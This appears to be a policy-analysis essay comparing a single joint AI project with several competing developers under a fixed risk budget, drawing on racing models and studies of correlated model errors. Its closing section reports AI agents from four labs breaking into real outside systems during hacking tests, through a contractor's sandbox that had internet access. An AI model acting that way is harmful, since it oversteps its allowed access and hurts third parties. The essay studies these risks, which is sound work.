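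These gains shrink when the attempts resemble one another. Each result then has a part that all attempts share and a part that belongs to it alone, and choosing the best of five improves only the second part. If the correlation between any two attempts is ρ, the gain falls by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between attempts | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
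| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

At a correlation of 0.8, five attempts are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

To turn these gains into a value for m, let v be the standard deviation of a generation's value as a fraction of its average value, and let g be the gain from the table. Then:

m = 1 + v × g

For five independent developers to make a generation worth 1.5 times as much, v has to be 0.43. One developer's generation would then typically be worth between 0.57 and 1.43 times the average, a wide but believable range. With a correlation of 0.8 between developers, v has to be 0.96. If values follow a bell curve, about one generation in seven would then have negative value, so m = 1.5 is a generous figure for developers who think alike.

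The bell curve could understate the value of parallel attempts if progress depends on rare breakthroughs. Suppose an ordinary attempt yields 1 unit of benefit, but each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of a breakthrough worth 10. One developer can expect 1.9 units. Five developers have a 41 percent chance of at least one breakthrough, and their best result is worth about 4.7 units on average, so m is almost 2.5. In the running example, the five developers overtake the joint project once m exceeds 2. Much of the disagreement about duplicated work is therefore about whether AI advances through steady improvements that any competent developer would make or through unlikely ideas that someone must be free to try.

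The recent record gives some support to both views. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By April 2025, Anthropic, xAI and Google had all released reasoning models. The idea spread from one developer to several within about seven months, as supporters of parallel attempts would hope. But that speed also suggests that several companies were already close to the idea. The many small changes in the lead since then look more like steady improvement than a series of breakthroughs.

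### How different the developers are

The leading companies build similar products for the same customers, and researchers move between them. More variety may come from the new laboratories some of those researchers have founded. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 such "neolabs" founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code.

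Some neolabs pursue safety in ways the large companies do not. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, says a safe superintelligence is its only goal and only product. Outside the neolabs, the startup Conjecture has investigated an architecture that limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit, wants safety mechanisms whose guarantees experts can analyse before deployment. If one of these approaches worked, it could be worth far more than another model that scores a point higher on an index.

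These laboratories are evidence of varied research, but not of varied frontier development. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released a model in November 2026 with an unusual design that reuses layers of its network. Artificial Analysis gave it 20 points, in the same month that Fable 5.2 reached 65. Because the model is small, its score is weak evidence of how the design would perform at full scale. But a laboratory working at that level uses very little of a risk budget meant for the frontier.

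A world with one joint project could therefore keep much of this variety by letting small laboratories continue to test ideas below the frontier. These laboratories might find it harder to raise money, because investors who put billions into a neolab presumably hope that it will one day build frontier systems itself. Some ideas may also work only on large models, and an independent laboratory would have to persuade the joint project to try those.

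### Prices and access

Competition can make the same capability more useful by lowering its price. Artificial Analysis found that near-frontier capability became two to three times cheaper during the eight days of launches in July. On the firm's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower than Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored one point higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at about half the cost.

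OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on their most expensive product lines. In September each charged $10 per million tokens of input, the units of text that a model reads, and $50 per million tokens of output. Anthropic then launched Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. On 17 November OpenAI cut the same rates by 20 percent for its new Astra model, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, which brings them to $8 and $40. Two firms that charge identical prices may be competing hard or may be tacitly avoiding competition, but in this case both prices fell.

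Competition also affects who gets access. In September a subscriber could use Astra for $20 a month, while Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 only on plans starting at $100. By November Anthropic had made Fable 5.2 available on all its paid plans. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence, argues that rivalry gives companies a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would not naturally have that incentive, and could charge monopoly prices or keep its best systems for its sponsors.

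Prices can fall without every seller building its own frontier system. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The dangerous development work would then happen once, while customers could still choose between sellers. This would capture only part of the benefit of competition, because the sellers would all depend on one supplier and could not undercut it with a more efficient model of their own. The project's managers could also change the terms later, since the project would not need to please customers to survive.

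### Parallel teams inside one project

A joint project could also try to copy the research benefits of competition. Nelson's strategy suits such a project because somebody has to compare the early results and stop the weaker efforts. The project could assign five teams to the same problem, make them share their findings, and build only the best design at full scale. Independent companies can't easily do this, since none will abandon its own model just because a competitor's looks more promising.

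This advantage depends on stopping the parallel attempts in time. If all five teams trained separate frontier systems, the joint project would take on the same repeated risk as five developers. Teams inside a single project might also race one another, as Forethought warns, though perhaps less intensely than separate developers would.

A single organisation would find it harder to reproduce independent management. Its teams would share the same leaders, the same budget process and probably the same view of which ideas are foolish, so their results would be highly correlated. Management varies in quality across competing companies, and customers and investors can move their money to the better ones. A joint project has only one management, and if that is average, the project will probably do worse than the best of five companies, however many teams it contains.

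Forethought also expects that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, although it could pool everybody's computing power. Bureaucracy matters less under a risk budget than in a race. The joint project in the example has ten years to complete five generations, or two years for each. If committees take eighteen months over work that a company could do in six, the project still finishes before the budget period ends, although people wait longer for the benefits. Bureaucracy does lasting damage if it leads the project to choose worse ideas, because a poor generation uses as much of the risk budget as a good one.

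### The running example with parallel attempts

Suppose that better results, lower prices and wider access together make each generation worth 1.5 times as much when five developers build it. The five developers complete 2.5 generations within the budget, which are then worth as much as 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 generations from a single developer. The joint project completes 5, so the added value from parallel attempts closes half the gap.

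The figure of 5 excludes any benefit from parallel teams within the joint project. If testing several designs on small models raised the value of each generation by a tenth without adding risk, the project's total would be 5.5.

The result looks quite different with fewer developers. Assume that the extra value grows with the number of developers in the same proportion as the expected best of several attempts, so that five developers reach m = 1.5. With three quarters of the risk in common, as before, the 1 percent budget gives:

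| Developers | Generations completed | Value of each generation (m) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.24 | 4.97 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.36 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.66 | 2.6 |

Two developers do almost exactly as well as the joint project, while ten do about half as well. Each additional developer adds as much risk as the one before but less benefit.

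## Racing between developers under a fixed risk limit

In the comparison so far, developers are equally careful whether or not a rival is close behind them. Racing means giving up safety for speed because a rival might finish first, and it raises the risk of every generation the rivals build. The factor k in the general formula represents this increase and has equalled 1 until now.

Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races for more than a decade. They broadly agree that competition can make developers less careful, but they disagree about whether greater danger restrains a race or intensifies it. Most of their models include no limit on total risk, and a binding limit changes what the results mean.

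### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team also has a level of enmity e, from 0 (it does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

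Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

s = μ / (e × n)

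If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams increases the danger because each is less likely to win at its current level of safety, and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
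|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but it takes almost none if a rival is just behind. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

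More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. This is because only teams that know they are weak cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues considered merging teams the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

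Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so additional teams add risk only by making one another careless. This effect is separate from the repeated risk-taking in the running example, and the two would multiply. However, the model describes a single race for a single prize, which fits frontier generations poorly. The lead in AI has changed hands many times since 2024, and the companies that lost it are still in business.

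### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms split the same pool of industry resources, they put a larger share of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

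They also found a critical market size, below which each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the research from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But letting a rival win is worth −0.4 × 200, or −80, so each firm still tries to build it first.

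Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the industry reaches the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because they have enough for both development and safety. Cutting every firm's computing power might therefore make a small industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a cautious public developer could help, though only in some circumstances.

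The argument about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources, but competition attracts investors. New laboratories have raised billions of dollars that would probably not have gone to an established company, and some of that money may pay for safety research that would not otherwise happen. The argument that firms have reason to race even for a negative prize is more robust, since it assumes only that they cannot escape a catastrophe by staying out.

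### Similar rivals and early releases

Competition can also lead to too much caution. Choi and colleagues modelled two firms that can each release an AI system now or wait until a second period. Either system may be unsafe. A firm that releases its system learns whether it is safe and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can run beta tests, but these are not fully reliable. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

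In the cases they analysed, the immediate payoff from an early release is negative, so two firms maximising their joint profit might both wait. Competing firms may both release early because each hopes for a head start. The head start is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 percent of the time when the risks are independent and 80 percent of the time when they coincide. A premature release is therefore more likely when the systems are similar and their risks coincide.

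This result weakens one advantage of similar developers. In the running example, a larger common risk allows more generations within the same budget, because the developers' failures overlap. But if similarity also encourages developers to race, k rises and they lose some of those extra generations.

The opposite problem arises when beta tests are unreliable and the systems are so alike that one release reveals whether the other is safe. Each firm would then rather let its rival release first and learn from the result. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, firms go from releasing too early to entering too little, and eventually none releases early, with or without competition. In some cases both firms release early only because each expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. A credible agreement might change those expectations without a merger.

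All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. That is realistic for a model that gives bad medical advice, but not if the first unsafe release could cause a permanent loss of control, because nobody would then have a chance to learn from it.

### Whether shared ruin deters anybody

It seems natural that developers would slow down if the catastrophe they might cause were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference once a race is under way. In a simplified version of his argument, let p be the probability that the first AGI causes ruin, D the cost of ruin to each developer, V the value of deploying first and S the value of coming second. A developer that deploys first expects:

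(1 − p) × V − p × D

If its rival deploys first, it expects:

(1 − p) × S − p × D

The difference is (1 − p) × (V − S), which does not depend on D, the harm from ruin. With p at 30 percent, V at 100 and S at 0, going first is worth 70 more than coming second. Once D exceeds about 233, both developers expect to lose from deployment, but each still wants to deploy before the other. Tan calls this the "suicide region". It grows with D because a worse catastrophe makes more deployments harmful without reducing the advantage of going first.

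Two remedies follow from the same arithmetic. Liability that falls only on the developer who deploys an unsafe system would restore a cost that does not cancel out. An agreement to share the prize would bring S closer to V and remove the reason to hurry. Tan expects that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not deter developers, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

The cancellation holds only if p is the same whoever deploys. If a developer's system has a probability of ruin p₁ and its rival's has p₂, the difference between going first and coming second gains the term (p₂ − p₁) × D. A developer that believes its rival is more reckless therefore has more reason to hurry the larger the catastrophe would be. Likewise, a developer that knows hurrying would make its own system the more dangerous one has more reason to wait as the size of the catastrophe grows. If every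 developer considers itself the responsible one, fear of catastrophe could speed up the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds this threshold. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

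The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. Let g be the speed of safety progress, with 1 as the fastest possible speed of development. Let α be the rate at which a firm gains from its own progress, and β the rate at which it loses from its rival's. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, depending on what the firms expect of each other.
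- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If λ = 0.9, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, while one that slows down to let a racing rival catch up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396. The leader therefore races for a gain of 1.5 percent, although both firms would do better if they slowed down together.

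The two models differ mainly in what happens to the loser. In Tan's model, the second mover gets almost nothing, and holding back doesn't make the world safer because its rival deploys anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower keeps earning and may catch up, and a leader that pauses lowers the danger at once because its system determines the level of danger. This second model is closer to the ordinary generations of frontier systems that a risk budget would mostly cover. Tan's assumptions fit better if a developer is about to build something that could stop all its rivals.

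### How much racing might cost

Gan calculated how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard H before a lab in a race is willing to accept the delay. With three labs, the reduction must be about 0.083. Under a common rule that binds all three, 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 from the chance to take a commercial prize from the others.

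A race with more labs is faster and more dangerous. The table covers the whole advance in Gan's model, up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Its last column compares each race with a common rule that may delay the advance by at most a year. Under that rule, the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard compared with the common rule |
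|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% | 2.2 times |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 2.6 times |

Gan assumed that the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the differences come from racing alone, and the last column is a rough guide to k. But its figures are sensitive to the choice of common rule. If the rule could delay development for as long as the labs jointly wanted, three racing labs would create more than 20 times as much hazard as they would under the rule.

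The calculation offers an explanation for racing but is not evidence that labs are racing, because Gan chose how strongly the prize depends on speed so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The result also depends heavily on the assumed danger. In the main case, racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and a racing lab would require 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as a common rule would. If the probability were 25 percent, the lab would require about 7 times as much.

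In these calculations, one lab slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace set by the rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs had to keep to that pace. Bueno de Mesquita also expects rivals to slow down if one lab credibly commits to doing so, but Gan's figures suggest that their response may be too weak to replace a rule.

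### What a binding limit changes

Under a binding limit, racing cannot raise the total risk. A developer that takes more risk to finish a generation sooner has less of its share left for the next one. Racing therefore reduces the progress developers can make within the limit.

Suppose a developer's share of the risk budget allows five careful generations, each taking two years. If the developer hurries, a generation takes one year but uses 1.5 times as much risk. The careful developer finishes its third generation in year 6 and its fifth in year 10. The hurried one finishes its third in year 3 and has too little of its share left for a fourth. It leads from year 1 until the careful developer catches up in year 6, and falls behind in year 8.

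The longer customers stay with the early leader, the more a developer gains by hurrying. It has good reason to save its risk allowance if customers switch to the best AI model each year, but to use it all quickly if the first company to automate a customer's business keeps that customer for a decade. A binding limit therefore weakens the motive to race without removing it, and k should be lower than in models where extra risk has no downside for the developer.

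A risk limit also changes how developers respond when safety research succeeds. In Gan's model of a race without a risk limit, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Under a risk budget, developers would use the entire gain to make further progress, which is the budget's purpose. A company that halved the risk of each generation could build twice as many generations, so it would have a commercial reason to do safety research that it would not have without the limit.

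But competition makes every fraction of a percentage point of allowed risk valuable, and a developer can also exceed its share by understating its risk. If all five developers persuaded assessors to accept figures a third below the truth, their reported risk would total 1 percent, the whole budget, while their actual risk would be 1.5 percent. A joint project might also understate its risk to please its sponsors, but it would not fear that a less honest rival was getting ahead.

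To prevent this, assessors would have to look inside the companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a case in which firms cannot see each other's systems until some time after they are developed. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger hidden lead, and at intermediate levels of hazard the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum risk threshold enforced by outside assessors, but warns that it would take more preparation than other rules and might be hard to carry out competently. The assessors would need to recognise when a company was using AI to automate its own AI research.

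When developers share enough information for rivals to verify their restraint, the leader can also learn how close the runner-up is. To prevent this, developers could give assessors full access and let rivals learn only whether each company had kept to its share of the risk budget, but rivals would then have to trust the assessors.

Developers would also lobby for larger shares of the risk budget. A company that won an extra tenth of the budget from a competitor would benefit both from being able to build more and from the competitor having to build less. Critics of pacing already warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A joint project would have no rival to take a share from, although it could still lobby for a larger total budget.

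If the limit is weak, racing pushes total risk over the budget. In the running example, five careful developers create 0.40 percentage points of risk per generation. If they hurry and k is 1.5, they create 0.60 points. If they still build the 2.5 generations that would have fit within the budget with careful development, the total risk is 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. If nothing stops them until they have built five generations, it reaches 3 percent.

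Controls on safety effort alone may not keep risk within the limit. When Gan required every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing labs raised the share they spent on research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from customers. The probability of catastrophe fell to 53.6 percent, but it was only 4.1 percent when labs with the same safety spending followed a common rule on speed. Gan concludes that the audits in the White House Accord could lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

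### Competition on safety and rivalry inside a project

Competition can also push developers towards safety. Forethought suggests that companies could scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A joint project would face much less of this pressure.

The argument is strongest for failures that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A company whose coding assistant deletes files, for example, will lose business. But customers cannot tell whether a model carried a 0.2 or a 0.3 percent chance of disaster. The paper also finds that companies neglect the research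 needed to prevent rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

A risk budget could make those hidden differences matter commercially, because each company's estimated risk would determine how much it could build. Companies would also have a reason to expose a rival that understated its risk. This would work less well if outsiders could not detect the understatement, or if companies preferred to keep quiet about a practice they all shared.

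A joint project may also involve racing, since its teams could compete to have their design chosen for the next full-scale system. If this rivalry raised the risk of each generation by a tenth, the joint project in the running example would complete 4.5 generations instead of 5. Its managers could change how they reward the teams, which is easier than changing the incentives of independent companies.

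Forethought also thinks governments could feasibly regulate away many of the bad effects of racing between Western companies. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that is simpler than a risk threshold. Companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Every company would face the same delay, so none would lose its place by waiting.

The US government has already intervened case by case. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 it in effect curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The paper calls the result a de facto licensing scheme, but adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI. These interventions show that a government can hold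 back a particular model, but enforcing a cumulative limit on several companies for ten years is a much bigger task.

A strong objection to merging companies just to stop them from racing is that regulation could do this instead. A world able to enforce a risk budget could probably also enforce rules against the worst forms of haste. The joint project's remaining advantage is that it doesn't depend on rules between rivals, which may have gaps.

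### A Western project and the race with China

The joint project in this comparison is worldwide, but many actual proposals would merge only Western or American companies. Such a merger would end the race among those companies but not their race with China.

Merging could make that race less intense. If the Western companies pooled their computing power, they might move faster at first and increase their lead. With a larger lead, their country could more easily slow down when the technology becomes most dangerous.

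Forethought doubts it would work out this way. China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently than the West. It might try harder to steal the Western project's models, or to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel out the gain from pooled computing power. A government that created the project to beat China might find a pause politically impossible, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought considers the net effect on racing unclear, though its best guess is that the race with China would probably intensify.

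A Western project and a single Chinese rival count as two developers for the risk budget, so they avoid most of the duplicated risk of five companies. In the example, two developers that don't race produce almost the same benefit as a joint project, 4.97 compared with 5. But a race between two governments could be fiercer than one between companies. If k were 2 for the two national projects, their total benefit would fall to about 2.5. Five companies in a milder race, with k at 1.5, would do just as well. Merging the Western companies therefore helps only if it does not replace commercial competition with a much more intense race between nations.

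### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some support to both the pessimistic and the hopeful models. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves much the same way when it knows how close its rival is.

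In August and September, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and paused training of its latest models again in September. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. No agreement obliged their rivals to do the same. These pauses count against the strongest form of Tan's claim that warning shots do not deter, and fit the prediction that firms become more careful as the danger to themselves rises. But the pauses were short, and both companies had released new leading models by November.

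Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier, and the support it received from rival executives, are weaker evidence than the pauses because statements are easy to make. We would expect such statements if companies were in the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each would prefer that everybody slowed down but cannot bring it about alone. In the Harris School's account, Bueno de Mesquita says a firm may support industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so its support need not be a sign of public spirit. Whatever their motives, a binding limit requires only that firms keep to their shares when they can see that others do.

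Not everyone accepts that the danger justifies a slower pace. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* follows up an assessment of an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace frontier development. The assessment found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but it was less clear how much this would accelerate AI or create severe risks. The assessment supported preparing to pace development, partly to avoid a political backlash that might lead to broad bans on new data centres.

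### The running example with racing

Suppose that racing under the binding limit raises the risk of each generation by half (k = 1.5). Five developers then create 0.60 points of risk per generation instead of 0.40, so they complete about 1.7 generations instead of 2.5. Each generation is still worth 1.5 times as much as a single developer's, so their total benefit falls from 3.75 to 2.5, while the joint project's remains 5.

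The figure of 1.5 is invented, like the others. It would be too high if developers saved their shares for later generations, and too low if early leaders kept their customers for years. The calculation also assumes that haste raises the common risk and each developer's own risk equally, as it might if all the companies skipped the same tests. If haste raised each developer's own risk by half but left the common risk unchanged, each generation would create 0.525 points of risk and the total benefit would be about 2.9.

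Racing may also get worse with more developers. The last column of the table uses the values of k from Gan's race without a risk limit. Those values are probably too high for a world with a binding limit.

| Developers | No racing | k = 1.5 for every group | k from Gan's race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.97 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Two developers lose much less than five if the pressure to race depends on how many rivals each has. Five developers with k at 1.5 would match the joint project only if a generation of theirs were worth 3 times as much as a single developer's, up from 2.

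## Shared flaws, security and the danger of a single point of failure

A joint project has no rivals to race, but it can still make mistakes. Critics call it a single point of failure, meaning one part whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on it. The phrase covers three worries: an error that the project overlooks could reach everyone who uses its AI, people outside the project might be unable to find that error, and thieves or saboteurs would need to break into only one organisation. Addressing one worry doesn't necessarily address the others. For example, even a perfectly guarded project could pass a mistake on to all its users.

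### An error that reaches everyone

Choi and colleagues warn that if banks and hospitals all depend on very few AI systems, a bug in one system could disrupt large parts of the economy at once. With several suppliers, some banks and hospitals would keep working.

Such backups reduce catastrophic risk only when the catastrophe would require every system to fail at once. Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse mostly don't require that, because one dangerous system is enough to cause them.

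Even where backups help, shared flaws limit the benefit. In the running example, each developer has a 0.2 percent risk per generation, of which 0.15 percentage points come from a flaw common to all. Suppose a catastrophe happened only if every system failed together. With one supplier, the risk would be 0.2 percent. With five, it would be about 0.15 percent, since the common flaw would still affect all of them. If the five systems' failures were fully independent, the risk would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

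*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a job market in which each employer interviews the top-ranked quarter of applicants. If all employers used the same language model to rank them, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each of 20 employers picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none. If the 20 employers had ranked applicants at random instead, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants whom every employer rejected were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. Still, using different models protected applicants much better than using one, though much less well than independent judgements would have.

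### Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the teams' programs fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more and compared their answers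 with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Working at separate universities did not prevent this, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson first examined affected programs from both. The researchers did not blame the specification, and some mistakes were easy to make. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers.

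About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. This may be because testing catches one-off mistakes and misses those that many people make. If this also holds for AI, better safety testing would lower each developer's risk but raise the proportion of that risk that developers have in common.

Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed together, but a risk budget depends on how often at least one fails. Their published counts imply that at least one of five programs picked at random from the 27 would fail on about 3,390 of the million cases on average. If no two programs ever failed on the same case, the figure would be about 3,510, so the overlap removes only 3 percent of the total. In the running example, this would correspond to a common share of about 4 percent instead of 75. The estimate is rough, because one poor program accounts for half of all the failures, but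 it shows that failures can coincide ten times as often as chance predicts and still be mostly separate.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial 200 cases. In the million-case test, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

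That excess is smaller than in 1986, but of the 210 pairs in which both programs had failures, 121 failed on identical cases. Many of the programs had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies and in different programming languages, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first test had any failures. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority.

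### Correlated errors in language models

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the hope that frontier developers will make different mistakes, because they build the most accurate models.

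A study of AI-written code suggests the opposite of that last point. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. For 66 percent of pairs of solutions, failures overlapped significantly more than they would by chance, but the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measure different things. A multiple-choice question may have one wrong answer that tempts every good model, while a program can go wrong in many ways. It is therefore unclear whether developers share more flaws as their models improve.

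Nogueira and colleagues also found more overlap on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where 72 percent of pairs overlapped significantly. This matters because catastrophes are likely to start in unusual situations that developers did not test well.

Different models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It reports that the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions. Some of the models' correlation may also come from events that would surprise any forecaster.

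The running example assumes a common share of three quarters, which implies a correlation of about 0.75 between any two developers' catastrophic failures when failures are rare. The similarity to 0.77 is a coincidence and does not confirm the assumption. Models often make forecasting errors, large and small, whereas a catastrophe is rare and may depend on a company's security, staff and release decisions as much as on its model. Together, the studies rule out independence but leave the common share very uncertain.

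### One contractor and four companies

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In September, the testing contractor Irregular confirmed that the breaches the four companies had disclosed from its tests were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular's test environment mistakenly had internet access, though the breaches had at first looked like separate failures.

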